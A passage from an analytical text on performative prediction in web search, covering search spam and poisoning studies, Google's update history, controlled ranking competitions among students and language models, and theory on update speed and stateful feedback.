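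Other search engines may soon learn from the same clicks. In its 2025 remedies opinion, the US District Court for the District of Columbia ordered Google to share some of its user-interaction data with qualified competitors. Courthouse News' *Federal judge largely sides with DOJ in finalizing remedy* (2025) reports that the two sides disagreed about how to share the data without risking leaks or letting Google veto recipients. A competitor that trained on these clicks without correcting for each result's position on Google's page would copy some of Google's ranking as well as learning what users prefer.

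Fake clicks are a more deliberate threat, and they are not technically difficult to produce. *Out of Site* (2019) describes AdNauseam, a browser extension that simulates clicks on advertisements to confuse the companies that track its users. A similar program could click on search results, though AdNauseam itself is not meant to change search rankings. Outsiders can't tell how many such clicks Google would detect, because its logs and filters are secret.

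Fake clicks should be most effective where genuine clicks are scarce. In the two-page example, B's owner would need 91 fake clicks to overtake A in a simple count over 1,000 searches. One person might manage that for a query with 1,000 searches a month, but a query with a million would need about 90,000.

Correcting for position bias can make this kind of cheating easier. If only 3% of users look at the tenth result, inverse propensity scoring makes one click there count as much as 20 clicks on the first result. A spammer whose page ranked tenth would then need far fewer fake clicks to move it up. Capping the weights, as Hager and colleagues did to reduce noise, would limit the damage but leave some of the position bias uncorrected.

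## Has the contest between rankers and spammers ever settled?

If web search met the conditions of Perdomo and colleagues' convergence theorem, each update would change the ranker by at most a fixed fraction, ρ, of the previous change. As updates got smaller, publishers would have less to react to, so the benefits of each update would last and spammers would keep using the same tactics. There could still be plenty of spam. In the link example with a = 1, publishers keep buying links after the weight on links has settled.

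These signs are easy to misread. Spammers may keep the same tactics because nobody is trying hard to stop them. For *Juice*, Wang, Savage and Voelker infiltrated a network of hacked websites that pushed scam pages up the rankings. They took the network's fairly small size and stable membership as a sign that it faced little opposition. Search companies also update their rankers for reasons other than spam. *Google preannounces December 2026 core update* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that the update, a broad change to the ranker, would affect longer queries and personalised results.

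The contest can still settle even when the benefit of a ranking change fades. In the link example with a = 1, raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.8 would cut the average loss from 0.31 to 0.20 if spam stayed the same. But publishers respond by buying more links, which raises the loss to 0.45. The weights still converge because these setbacks shrink from one round to the next.

### Poisoned results, 2010 to 2013

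In search poisoning, criminals break into ordinary websites and use the sites' good search rankings to attract customers for businesses that can't easily advertise, such as unlicensed pharmacies. Someone searching for a drug might click on a result for a university's parking page and land on an online pharmacy. The university may notice nothing, because the criminals' hidden program redirects only visitors who arrive from a drug-related search.

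*A Nearly Four-Year Longitudinal Study of Search-Engine Poisoning* (Leontiadis, Moore and Christin, 2014) tracked these attacks on Google from April 2010 to September 2013. The researchers ran all or some of 218 drug-related queries each day. From November 2010 onwards, 38.8% of the results were hacked pages that redirected visitors, while licensed pharmacies made up 0.2%. Redirecting pages were the largest group even for innocent queries, such as those about side effects.

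The redirecting pages' share of results rose from around 30% in late 2010 to nearly 60% in late 2012, despite several changes that should have reduced it. In the 30 days after Google launched Panda in February 2011, the share was 2.3% lower than in the 30 days before. But it was rising sharply by May, and the typical share in June was 15.5% higher than in April. Panda targeted low-quality sites, not hacked ones, so the brief drop may have been a side effect.

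Between October 2011 and March 2012, Google gradually stopped telling websites which query had brought each visitor. Attackers had used this information to decide whom to redirect, yet the share of redirecting pages was 9.9% higher after the change than before. Google had announced the change well in advance to help honest websites, but this also gave attackers time to prepare. Some began to use cookies, small files stored in the visitor's browser, to tell real customers from search engines' crawlers.

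The share of redirecting pages finally fell in 2013, after the major browsers had begun to hide people's queries from websites. Leontiadis and colleagues thought this was a plausible cause but did not claim to have proved it. Whenever redirecting pages became rarer, direct links to unlicensed pharmacies became more common, so attackers seem to have substituted one for the other.

The researchers also measured how long poisoned results lasted, counting the days between the first and last time they saw a hacked site redirect visitors who came from Google's results. An infection could end because the owner cleaned the site or because Google demoted it. Half of the 26,673 infections ended within 19 days, and a third within five. But 17% lasted at least six months, and 459 sites redirected visitors for two years or more.

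Defenders got faster, cutting the median infection from about 30 days in 2010 to about 15 by late 2013. Attackers responded by hacking more sites, and the number of infected sites per 100 results rose from about one to nearly four by late 2012. If attackers infect four times as many sites and each infection lasts half as long, twice as many infections are active at any moment. Attackers may also have changed targets. Universities' .edu sites were unusually slow to remove infections in 2010 but had caught up by mid-2011, when .org sites began to lag.

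Most of this evidence comes from one illegal trade on one search engine. The fall in 2013 could also have been an illusion if attackers had moved to methods the researchers' crawler missed. To check, the researchers ran unclassified pages through malware scanners and found hidden attacks in at most 7% of all results in 2013, too few to explain a drop of about 20 percentage points in redirecting pages.

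### Product reviews, 2022 to 2023

Businesses that operate legally also compete for rankings, and product review sites are a good example. Many use affiliate links, which earn the site a commission when a reader clicks through to a shop and buys something. The site can make money from a high ranking without testing any products.

For *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues wrote 7,392 queries of the form "best headphones" and "best anvils". They collected the top 20 results for each from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, a privacy service that shows Google's results. They did this once in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from late October until September 2023, gathering 6.6 million results in all.

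A program looked for affiliate links by comparing the links on each page with the typical addresses of nine large affiliate networks. It looked for signs of optimisation by measuring features such as the number of headings, the length of the text and how often words from the headings reappeared below. It assessed text quality with a standard readability score and the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. A low ratio indicates repetitive writing, although the ratio also tends to fall as a text gets longer.

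About 29% of Google's results had affiliate links, compared with 42% for Bing and 41% for DuckDuckGo, whose results were very similar to Bing's. Only 2.35% of pages in ClueWeb22, a research collection of 200 million popular pages, had them. On average, higher-ranked pages had more affiliate links and longer, simpler and more repetitive text. These averages don't show that any of these features caused a page to rank well.

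The researchers considered whether spam would grow steadily, shrink steadily, or come and go as search engines and publishers took turns adjusting, and judged the last most likely. Their main measure over time was the number of affiliate links that only 5% of pages exceeded. In Google's results, this number fell sharply after September 2022, again after an update in February 2023, and slightly after another in April. Between updates, pages with many affiliate links slowly became more common again.

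Bevendorff and colleagues did not calculate how fast the gains faded, but the first two drops were about five months apart and the last two seven weeks apart, so the recoveries they saw took weeks or months. Outright spam sites usually disappeared for good, often within two weeks of an update. Some review farms, which mass-produce shallow reviews, vanished after an update and later came back.

The largest drop is the hardest to explain. Bevendorff and colleagues credited it to two updates, one to the helpful content system and one for product reviews. But they collected no results between 24 August and 26 October 2022, and Google's list of ranking updates includes four in that gap, among them a core update and a spam update, any of which could have contributed.

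Bing changed even more than Google. Its figure for affiliate links fell by almost 70% between February and August 2023, though it remained high. Bing says less about its updates, so the researchers could not tell whether it had cracked down on spam or benefited when publishers reacted to Google's updates. The average type-token ratio fell in all the search engines' results, which suggests that the writing became more repetitive even as affiliate links declined.

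One year of search results for reviews can't show whether the contest was settling. Each drop in Google's affiliate spam was smaller than the last, and its results ended the year with somewhat less of it than they started with. That could be the start of convergence or the low point of a longer cycle. Reviews are also unusually profitable to manipulate. Good review sites use affiliate links too, so having one doesn't prove that a page is bad.

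*Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, by Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025), covers the following year with a much broader set of queries. In October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024, they ran 1.4 million queries that people had shared on social media. Only about 36% of the pages Google returned for a query in October were still there in March, and about 34% of March's pages remained in September. But the average quality score of the sites rose only from 0.782 to 0.792 over a period in which Google completed three core updates and two spam updates.

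The individual pages changed quickly, but the average quality stayed nearly the same. This would happen if new spam techniques soon cancelled each improvement to the search engine. It could equally reflect ordinary turnover in the news, or a measure too coarse to detect changes in quality. Robertson and colleagues scored whole sites, so a poor coupon page on a reputable newspaper's site would count as good.

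### The record of updates

Google's systems look for spam all the time, and the company announces a "spam update" when it makes a notable improvement to them. The counts below come from Google's list of announced updates, with the later 2026 updates added from trade reports.

| Year | Spam updates | Core updates |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2 | 2 |
| 2023 | 1 | 4 |
| 2024 | 3 | 4 |
| 2025 | 1 | 3 |
| 2026, to 8 December | 5 | at least 3 |

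The March 2026 spam update took less than a day to roll out, and the June and August updates each took two to three days. The fourth update began on 24 September, 37 days after the start of the August update, and took two weeks. Schwartz (2026), in *Google September 2026 Spam Update Is Done Rolling Out*, noted three bursts of ranking changes during the rollout. Google still described the update as a normal spam update.

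A fifth update began on 8 December. *Google December 2026 Spam Update Is Rolling Out* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google would not say what percentage of searches it affected. Without sizes, the dates cannot show whether updates are shrinking. Google may have split the same work into more releases, or started announcing more of what it does. A busy year is also not new, since Search Engine Roundtable lists four spam updates for 2021. Still, Google would have little reason to announce five notable improvements in one year if its filters had nearly stopped changing.

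### Strong feedback or a moving target?

The updates may continue because publishers respond too strongly for retraining to converge. If search cycles like the link example with a = 3, an old tactic should return whenever the ranker weakens its defenses against it. The review farms that vanished and came back fit this pattern.

It's also possible that the contest over each signal settles while spammers move on to the next one. Link spammers went from guestbooks to blog comments, and later ones bought links or built private networks of blogs. The criminals who poisoned search results for drugs changed how they redirected visitors, which sites they hacked and sometimes whether they redirected anybody. Google's documentation says its updates are partly meant to catch "new types of spam".

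The convergence theorem assumes that the distribution map stays the same, but a new type of spam changes it. In an example from Hardt, the average outcome is a base value plus half the model's prediction. This feedback is weak enough for retraining to converge if the base value is constant. But if outside events make the base value alternate between 1 and 0, the predictions never settle. They end up alternating between about 1.33 and 0.67, and, as in the theorem, the starting point stops mattering.

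From outside, this looks much like the cycle that strong feedback produces. Google could tell the two apart by leaving its ranker unchanged and watching whether spammers kept inventing new methods, but the experiment would harm its users.

Panda noticeably changed 11.8% of US queries at its launch in February 2011, while the signals Google added in April affected only about 2%. If the changes kept shrinking at that rate, the next would affect about 0.3%, so Panda might seem to be a signal that settled.

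The comparison is weak because the first figure measures the effect of introducing a whole new classifier, and the second measures the effect of adding a few signals to it. When Google extended Panda to other languages in August, the typical figure was 6–9%. The percentage of queries affected is also a poor measure of the harm to any one publisher, since eHow's decline dates from the second quarter of 2011, after the "smaller" April change. Comparisons with Panda continued as late as December 2026, when *The Panda-Style Update Happened* (Taylor, 2026) likened Google's November core update to Panda, though Google did not call it that. *Google Confirms November 2026 Core Update Is Complete* (Southern, 2026) reported that the update took nearly 14 days to roll out.

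None of the field studies shows the contest settling. The poisoning study is the strongest evidence against settling, because it lasted more than three years and attackers recovered from Panda within months. A moving target explains more of the record than strong feedback alone. Strong feedback would make the same tactics rise and fall, but it would not produce new ones. Both may contribute. The record doesn't contradict the theorem, because nobody has shown that web search meets its conditions.

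### Does a stable mixture fit better?

A stable mixture allows the ranker to keep changing, so it seems to fit the record better than a single stable model does, but not every changing ranker is a stable mixture. In the link example with a = 3, the weights alternate forever and do much worse than the best fixed weight would have done on the same data. We could call Google's rankers of the past five years a stable mixture only if we showed that no single ranker would have done better, on average, on the data of those years.

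Farina and Perdomo guarantee this, to within a small margin, for a company that uses a no-regret method, such as fitting each new model to the whole history of data with a strongly convex loss. But Google's Navboost uses only the last 13 months of clicks, and forgetting old data can stop the regret from shrinking. In the self-defeating forecast, where the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least ½ and 1 otherwise, a company that averages only the last 13 outcomes can switch between forecasts of 6/13 and 7/13 forever, with a regret of about 0.04 per round.

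The company would also have to judge every ranker by the same loss and choose from the same set of possible rankers throughout. Search companies break the first condition when they redefine spam and the second when they add a new signal. The guarantee also applies to a model chosen at random from all those so far, but doesn't cover the newest one, which is the one a search company normally uses. The average over past rankers can still describe the company's history.

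Publishers' slow reactions are less of an obstacle, because Farina and Perdomo extend their result to data that depend on every model deployed so far. It also covers several learners that affect one another's data, as Google and Bing do, if each uses a no-regret method.

Bevendorff and colleagues came close to the right kind of test when they compared the commercial search engines with ChatNoir, a research engine that ranks pages with the fixed formula BM25. They found affiliate links in 18% of ChatNoir's results and 29% of Google's. The definition of a stable mixture requires this kind of comparison, even if it seems unfair to Google because spammers were not trying to fool BM25. Under that definition, every rival is evaluated on the data that the mixture induced.

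ChatNoir's lower figure does not show that it was the better ranker. It searched a smaller collection, and only 39% of its results were reviews, compared with 54% of Google's, so it may have returned fewer affiliate links partly because it failed to find what people wanted. Google could run a proper test by using the pages and raters' scores it has stored over several years to check whether any one fixed ranker would have beaten the sequence of rankers it used.

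## What happens in controlled ranking competitions?

On the real web, outsiders see pages rise and fall without knowing whether the ranker or the pages changed. Researchers can avoid this problem by running small competitions with a ranker they choose, where they see every edit and every ranking. Kurland and Tennenholtz (2022), in *Competitive Search*, argue that publishers' reactions matter well beyond spam, because they affect how a search engine should rank pages.

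### The publisher game

In a publisher game, each player is a publisher who chooses a document. A ranking function puts the documents in order or gives each a chance of coming first. A publisher's payoff is usually the value of first place minus any cost of changing the document. The game is in a pure equilibrium if no publisher chooses at random and none could gain by changing only its own document.

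Search engines usually rank pages by their estimated probability of being relevant, a rule called the probability ranking principle. This serves users best if the pages are fixed, all users want the same thing, and the value of one page doesn't depend on the others. Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2017), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting*, proved that the principle can serve users badly when publishers choose what to write.

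Suppose two sewing sites can each write one page, about either buying or repairing a sewing machine, and people search for the two topics equally often. Only the top-ranked page counts, and its quality equals both the searchers' benefit and the publisher's payoff.

| | Quality on buying | Quality on repair |
|---|---|---|
| Site A | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Site B | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Under the probability ranking principle, site A writes about buying, where it always ranks first and earns 1.00. Site B can't outrank it there, so it writes a nearly worthless page about repair. The total benefit is 1.05. If the sites swapped topics, it would be 1.90.

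Now suppose the ranker flips a coin whenever two pages on a topic are almost equally good. Whatever site A does, site B will write about buying, since even half of 0.95 is more than 0.05. Site A would earn only 0.50 if it also wrote about buying, so it writes about repair and earns 0.95. The total is 1.90, and the ranker never flips the coin because each topic has only one page.

Ben Basat and colleagues show that when there are two publishers, a rule of this kind guarantees at least 59% of the best possible total in equilibrium. The probability ranking principle can deliver as little as about half. But if every page covers one topic and both publishers write equally well about everything, no ranking function has a better worst case than the principle. The model assumes that publishers earn exactly what users gain, which is not true of link farms.

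### Students who copied the winner

In *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory*, Raifer, Raiber and colleagues (2017) ran competitions among 52 students for 31 queries, such as "cheap internet" and "used car parts". Five students competed for each query (six in one case) over eight rounds, writing up to 150 words of plain text to earn extra exam credit. After each round they saw their rivals' documents and the ranking. The researchers did not tell them how the ranker worked. It was a learned model that combined 25 features, including how often the query's words appeared and how varied the vocabulary was.

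Students who lost copied the winners. The researchers examined documents that had lost at least four rounds in a row before winning. Over those rounds, the documents generally moved towards the winners on a feature, whether they had started above or below them. When first place changed hands, a program with no information about the ranker could often identify the new winner from how each document had changed and how closely it resembled the last winner. The program classified 87.8% of documents correctly as winners or losers, compared with 75.3% for calling every document a loser.

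The winner changed often. Only two students never won, and most never won more than three rounds in a row. The winning documents had similar features throughout, even though different students wrote them.

The share of relevant documents fell during the competition, partly because of the ranker Raifer and colleagues used. From the second round, it rewarded documents that differed from an example the researchers had given everyone, and some students made theirs different by adding irrelevant material. The researchers saw the decline as a harmful effect of SEO.

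The size of the prize may also have mattered. In the early rounds, many students hardly changed their documents even when they lost. From the fifth round, the researchers gave the winner more credit and the bottom two nothing. Keyword stuffing then increased, although a stuffed document had a 50% chance of dropping a place.

### Why copying makes sense

Raifer and colleagues also explain why a publisher who doesn't know the ranker might copy. Suppose all possible documents lie on a line from 0 to 1, perhaps ordered by how often they use the query's words. The publisher believes that scores rise to a single peak somewhere on the line and then fall.

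Suppose the publisher's document is at 0.2 and loses to one at 0.6. The peak must be above 0.2, because otherwise scores would fall from 0.2 to 0.6 and the publisher would have won. Moving lower therefore can't help. The peak could be anywhere above 0.2, including beyond 0.6.

The publisher's regret is the difference between what it earns and what it could have earned if it had known the ranker. A minimax-regret strategy minimizes the largest possible regret. If editing carries a tiny penalty that grows with the size of the edit, this strategy is to move to the nearest document that could still be at the peak. A loser therefore moves towards the winner but not past it, while the winner stays put. If every publisher does this, none can reduce its own worst-case regret by changing strategy.

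The students' ranker did not really have a single peak. The argument shows that copying is sensible for someone with little information, but not that it is the best way to beat a particular ranker. The winner may also have won partly by accident, and imitators can't tell which of its features helped.

### Ranking functions designed for stability

In *The Search for Stability*, Madmon, Pipano and colleagues (2023) studied publishers who know what searchers want but would rather keep their original pages. Each publisher's payoff is its chance of ranking first, minus a penalty that grows as its page moves further from the original.

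Suppose two shops each have a page that starts at 0 on a scale where 1 is the page searchers want. First place is worth £100 a month, and keeping a page at position x costs £80x² a month, perhaps because the page no longer suits the shop's regular customers. The ranker always puts the page closer to 1 first and splits ties evenly.

The game has no pure equilibrium. With both pages at 0, each shop earns £50 a month. Either could earn almost £100 by moving slightly closer to 1, so one does, and the other then moves a little further. They keep overtaking each other until one reaches 1, where it earns £20. The other would lose £30 by matching it, so it goes back to 0. With no close rival, the leader then moves back almost to 0, where the other shop can overtake it again.

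Madmon and colleagues propose two families of ranking function that replace the all-or-nothing contest with a gradual one. If dᵢ is page i's squared distance from the ideal page, and there are n publishers, the softmax family gives page i this chance of first place:

e^(−βdᵢ) / [e^(−βd₁) + … + e^(−βdₙ)]

A higher β makes softmax more like a hard ranking. The linear family uses this formula, where the slope a can be at most 1/n:

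1/n + a × (average distance of the other pages − dᵢ)

If two pages' distances differ by 0.01, a hard ranking puts the closer one first every time. Softmax with β = 5 puts it first about 51.2% of the time, and the linear function with a = ½ does so 50.5% of the time. A tiny improvement now earns a tiny reward, so the two shops have no reason to keep overtaking each other. In the example, they settle at these positions:

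| Ranking function | Position of both pages | Relevance of top page (1 − d) | Each shop's monthly payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, β = 1 | 0.24 | 0.42 | £45 |
| Linear, a = ½ | 0.38 | 0.62 | £38 |
| Softmax, β = 5 | 0.61 | 0.85 | £20 |
| Hard ranking | never settles | rises and falls | rises and falls |

Sharper competition helps searchers and hurts publishers. It can only get so sharp, because above a β of about 12, each shop would lose money at the shared resting point and would do better to return to its original page.

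Madmon and colleagues found the same trade-off in simulations with two publishers, running 500 simulations for each cost of changing a page. Every simulation with softmax or linear ranking converged, but most with hard ranking never did and went through the same cycle of racing and retreating. Hard ranking sometimes produced an almost perfect top page, but the publishers soon retreated from it, so softmax with β at 5 or 10 gave searchers more relevant results in the long run.

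With the linear function, convergence is certain as long as publishers change their pages one at a time and each change raises the publisher's payoff by more than some small amount. The proof uses a potential function, a number that rises by as much as the payoff of whichever publisher makes a change. This number has an upper limit, so the changes must eventually stop. Softmax has no such guarantee. Madmon and colleagues found a case with β = 5 in which two publishers can cycle forever through the same four pairs of documents, with each change raising the payoff of the publisher who makes it.

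The linear function works poorly with many publishers, because no page can have more than a 2/n chance of coming first. With ten publishers, even a perfect page competing with nine useless ones would come first only 20% of the time.

Publishers can stop changing their pages even under hard ranking. If changing a page cost nothing, both shops would move to 1 and stay there. Ben-Porat, Rosenberg and Tennenholtz prove in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games* that, in their model, publishers who keep improving their payoffs always reach a pure equilibrium under the probability ranking principle, while some other ranking methods don't guarantee this. Their publishers choose from a fixed list of topics, so they can't keep overtaking each other by ever smaller amounts.

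### Competing for several queries

A page usually competes for more than one query, which can prevent an equilibrium even when changing the page is free and everyone knows how the ranker works. *Competitive Retrieval* (Nachimovsky and Raiber, 2024) models publishers who each divide a page among several queries. A page's score for a query rises with the share of the page devoted to that query, up to a peak p, and then falls.

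Suppose two publishers compete for three queries and p is 0.6. A page can't devote 60% of its space to more than one query. Whatever one publisher writes, the other can give up the query its rival covers most and devote slightly more space than its rival does to each of the other two, winning two queries out of three. Either publisher can always do this to the other, so no pair of pages is an equilibrium. With two publishers and three queries, an equilibrium exists only if p is at most ½. Even then, publishers who always choose their best reply may repeat the same sequence of pages without reaching an equilibrium.

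Nachimovsky and Raiber also ran competitions for 84 students, with 30 topics, three queries per topic and ten rounds. The students competed against each other and against programs that used GPT-3.5. As before, they did not know how the ranker worked. The losers' documents became more like the winners', as in the earlier competitions, but this time the winners' features also kept changing, possibly because a student who had won one query kept editing to win the other two.

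With a ranker based on nine features, at least 65% of winning documents came first for all three queries, compared with fewer than 9% with a neural ranker, which scored the text directly with a language model. The neural ranker ordered the documents quite differently for different wordings of the same question, so a student who edited for one wording could easily lose on another.

### When language models compete

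*CSP* (Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues, 2025) replaced the students with small language models, each with fewer than ten billion parameters. Four or five copies of the same model competed for each of 30 queries over 30 rounds. Each copy had a different persona, such as an English teacher or a professional editor, and saw some of the earlier rankings.

The language models also copied winners, and their documents were less varied than those from a student competition with the same ranker. With Gemma 2, only about half of the documents in a game were eventually distinct. Telling Llama 3.1 not to copy produced more distinct documents, but they were mostly less relevant and of lower quality. The choice of language model affected the competition more than the choice of ranker did.

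The models' edits became smaller over the rounds and then levelled off, even though the rankers used a hard ordering, so hard ranking evidently doesn't always cause an endless race. These models may have settled because they imitated rather than calculating their best reply, and their instructions also told them to stay close to their original documents. Some of the similarity arose because every player in a game was the same model. Publishers who used different models might copy each other less.

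### Making results more varied

A search engine could discourage copying by favouring variety in its results. In *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification*, Reinman, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) analysed two existing methods that fill the results page from the top down. xQuAD favours pages on aspects of the query that higher results have not covered well, while xMMR favours pages that differ from those above them.

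xQuAD can lead every publisher to write the same page. If searchers' interests are spread evenly around an average, each publisher does best by aiming a page at that average, whatever the others write. If interests are uneven, there may be no equilibrium. Reinman and colleagues give an example of this with three publishers, where 75% of searchers want one thing and 25% another.

xMMR always has an equilibrium with two publishers, in which their pages differ, but it may have none with three. Reinman and colleagues therefore propose a third method, which scores each page by how much searchers would gain from it in the next free position. They assume the publisher would earn the same amount there.

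This method guarantees that an equilibrium exists. The ranker breaks ties in a fixed order, so the first publisher can write the best page for the top position, the second can write the best page for second place given the first, and so on. The pages will differ if searchers value novelty, but they may be identical under other measures of searchers' benefit. The theorem doesn't show that publishers who start with other pages will reach the equilibrium.

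### What this means for retraining

The theorems on retraining assume that each ranker θ produces a single data distribution, D(θ). The two shops competing under hard ranking break this assumption, because their pages never stop changing. A search company that crawled them during the race would collect different data from one that crawled after the retreat, even if both used the same ranker.

Hard ranking causes this because a tiny difference in score decides who gets the whole £100. The same kind of jump stops the forecasts from settling in Example 3.4. Linear ranking removes the jump and gives each ranker one predictable response. In the example, if the company moved the page it treats as ideal by 0.1, both shops would move their pages by about 0.04. The convergence theorem requires a limited response of this kind, along with conditions on the loss.

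Softmax and linear ranking are not stable mixtures, because each is a single fixed ranker that randomises the order of pages.

None of these competitions tested the full loop, because the rankers didn't learn from the documents as the rounds went on. Nachimovsky and Raiber trained their feature-based ranker partly on documents from earlier competitions. An experiment that retrained the ranker on the new documents after every round, while publishers kept responding, would test the theory much more directly.

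### What the competitions leave out

Students competed for a few points of course credit, while a real shop may gain or lose hundreds of pounds a month. With more at stake, publishers would probably edit more often and take more risks. They would also have more options than the students, who could change only a short text. A business can buy links, and the criminals who poisoned drug searches hacked other people's sites.

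The number of competitors was also fixed, which hides a serious weakness of smoother ranking. Suppose one perfect page competes with a spammer's 200 useless ones, each at the maximum distance of 1. Hard ranking always puts the perfect page first. Under softmax with β = 5, each useless page has only a small chance of ranking first, but together they take first place about 57% of the time. Under linear ranking, they take it about 99% of the time. A search engine that used either method would first have to filter out spam or limit how many pages one publisher could enter.

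Controlled competitions reproduce only some of the secrecy of real web search. Madmon and colleagues assume that publishers know the ranker. The students didn't know theirs, but it stayed almost the same from the second round on, so the previous round's winner was still a useful guide. Google's ranker changes all the time, so a publisher who copies last year's top page may be copying features that no longer help.

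## How do speed, delay and memory change the outcome?

The basic theory of performative prediction leaves out two features of the real web. Publishers may need months to respond to a new ranker, and the effects of earlier rankers linger.

### Who moves first

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a move and a follower responds to it. Most research on people who adapt to a model treats the company that deploys the model as the leader. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) argues that who leads depends on which side updates more often.

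The running example is an email spam filter. If the filter stays in place for many months, spammers do best to write the emails most likely to get past it. The company leads, because it chooses a filter and the spammers adapt. If the company instead retrains every couple of hours while spammers change their emails once a week, a trick that beats the current filter will stop working within hours. Spammers then do better to choose emails that will still get through after the filter has reacted, so they lead and the company follows.

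Zrnic and colleagues call a company "proactive" if it updates more slowly than the people it affects, and "reactive" if it updates faster. They divide time into epochs, in which the slower side updates once and the faster side updates many times, getting close to its best reply.

Theorem 3.1 covers the proactive company. In each epoch, the company deploys a slightly altered model, waits for people to respond and shifts towards versions with a lower loss. Its average loss approaches that of the performatively optimal model, the lowest any leader could achieve. This result requires the loss after people respond to be a convex function of the model's parameters, without very steep slopes. Progress can be slow, because halving the guaranteed bound on the excess loss takes sixteen times as many epochs.

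Theorem 3.6 covers the reactive company, which retrains within each epoch until it has its best reply to the current data. If the people on the other side learn by a no-regret method and change their behavior smoothly, both sides' average losses approach those of the game in which the people move first.

One of the paper's examples shows that the company can do better by following. In it, the company predicts quality from a signal with variance 1, and the correct weight on the signal is 1. Publishers can all inflate the signal by the same amount μ, up to a limit of 2. The company's best weight is then 1/(1 + μ²), so the inflation adds μ/(1 + μ²) to each publisher's score.

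| | Inflation | Weight on the signal | Gain in publishers' scores | Company's added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company leads | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Publishers lead | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Both sides do better when publishers lead than when the company does. When the company leads, publishers face a fixed weight, so they inflate the signal as much as they can. When publishers lead, they know that too much inflation will make the company distrust the signal, so they stop at 1.

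Zrnic and colleagues prove a similar result for logistic regression, a standard method that estimates the probability that an item is good. In their setup, agents can change the features of bad items only, and only up to a limit. Neither side does worse when the agents lead than when they follow. In simulations with a limit of 2, both sides did better with the agents leading when 10% or 50% of the items were good. Who led made no difference when 90% were good, or when the limit was 1.

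These examples treat everyone who responds to the model as a single player, which describes the web poorly. If the Leeds sewing-machine shop buys fewer links to protect the value of links in general, Google's weight on links will hardly change, and the shop's rivals will overtake it. Groups sometimes coordinate. Zrnic and colleagues cite research on ride-sharing drivers who logged off together until the shortage pushed up fares. But link buyers compete, so they have little reason to buy fewer links.

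### Penguin as a test of speed

Google's Penguin filter against link spam ran in occasional batches for four years and then began to run continuously. Search Engine Land's *Google updates Penguin, says it now runs in real time* lists the dates and Google's estimates of how many queries each run affected.

| Date | Queries affected | Days since the previous run |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April 2012 | about 3.1% | – |
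| 26 May 2012 | under 0.1% | 32 |
| 5 October 2012 | about 0.3% | 132 |
| 22 May 2013 | 2.3% | 229 |
| 4 October 2013 | about 1% | 135 |
| 17 October 2014 | about 1% | 378 |
| 23 September 2016 | not given | 707 |

A site demoted by Penguin could not recover until the next run. A shop demoted in October 2014 could remove every bought link the next day and still have to wait almost two years. Illyes (2016) explained in *Penguin nay là một phần của thuật toán cốt lõi*, the Vietnamese edition of Google's announcement, that Penguin would now reassess pages soon after Google recrawled them. It would also reduce the effect of spam instead of lowering a whole site's ranking.

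The slow filter created more mixed incentives than the theory suggests. In theory, spammers should have exploited it as fully as they could, then held back once it could react quickly. But suppose bought links add £500 a month to a shop's profit, a penalty costs £2,000 a month, and the filter runs once a year. A shop that buys links just after one run gains £6,000 before the next, then loses £24,000 while it waits for the following run to lift the penalty. An owner who cares about the shop's name should therefore not buy links, but a spammer with a disposable site can take the £6,000, abandon the site and start another.

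After 2016 the spammer would have less time to profit, but the shop would have less to fear, because Google mostly just cancelled the benefit of the links. The change Google announced affected both the speed and the punishment, so even perfect data on link buying could not show the effect of speed alone.

If spam built up while Penguin was idle, longer gaps should have led to larger effects, but the run after 378 days affected fewer queries than the run after 229. This comparison is weak because Google was changing the filter as well as rerunning it. Google also said it would not comment on future refreshes, which ended the series of published figures.

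A filter can run continuously without being revised continuously. In the theory, a fast company changes its model in response to new tactics. Penguin could instead apply the same rule to fresh pages every day, so publishers would see the rule's effects sooner and might learn to evade it faster. Google still releases some improvements to its spam filters in batches. Search Engine Roundtable (2025) reported that the August 2025 spam update was the first since December 2024 and did not target link spam.

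The hackers who poisoned search results for drugs prepared for a change that Google had announced. This shows that spammers can plan ahead, but not that they hold back to avoid provoking a reaction. Penguin's history therefore neither confirms nor refutes the prediction about who leads.

### When old data carry over

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replace the distribution map D(θ) with a transition map, which takes both the present data d and the new model θ:

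next data = Tr(d; θ)

The same ranker can produce different data, depending on what was on the web when it was deployed. An equilibrium is a "stable pair" of a model and a data distribution, where keeping the model in place leaves the data unchanged and retraining on the data returns the same model.

To guarantee that retraining reaches a stable pair, Brown and colleagues limit how strongly the next data depend on both the present data and the model. If two webs are a distance D apart and their rankers are a distance d apart, the next two webs may be at most ε × (D + d) apart. The loss must be smooth and strongly convex, as before. Retraining then converges if

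ε(1 + β/γ) < 1

In the notation of the basic theorem, this condition is ρ + ε < 1, where the old one was ρ < 1. The extra ε appears because the combined distance is the sum of the distance between the webs and the distance between the rankers. After one round, the webs are at most ε(D + d) apart, and after retraining, the rankers are at most β/γ times that far apart. The combined distance shrinks if ε and εβ/γ, which is ρ, add up to less than 1. Since β can't be smaller than γ, ε must be below ½.

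A small example shows why the condition has to be stricter. Suppose a model forecasts an outcome that equals 1 plus 0.6 times the forecast, and each retrained forecast equals the last outcome. The forecasts settle at 2.5. If the outcome also includes 0.6 times the previous outcome, each outcome is 1 plus 1.2 times the last one. Starting from 1, the outcomes run 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, and grow without limit.

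In that example, the past adds to the feedback, but old data can steady the process if they only replace some of the new data. In the link example with a = 3, retraining never settles if every page responds to the latest weight. It does settle if, in each round, half the pages, chosen at random, keep their old links and the other half respond to the new weight. Starting with no spam and a weight of 1, the weights are then 1, 0.18, 0.29, 0.39, 0.41 and 0.40, and they settle at 0.4045.

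The cycle stops because the company still sees some spam after it lowers the weight on links, so it doesn't quickly raise the weight again. The weight settles at the same value that retraining on the whole history reached. Brown and colleagues' theorem does not cover this case, since it requires more than half of the data to turn over in each round. That condition is sufficient for convergence but not necessary.

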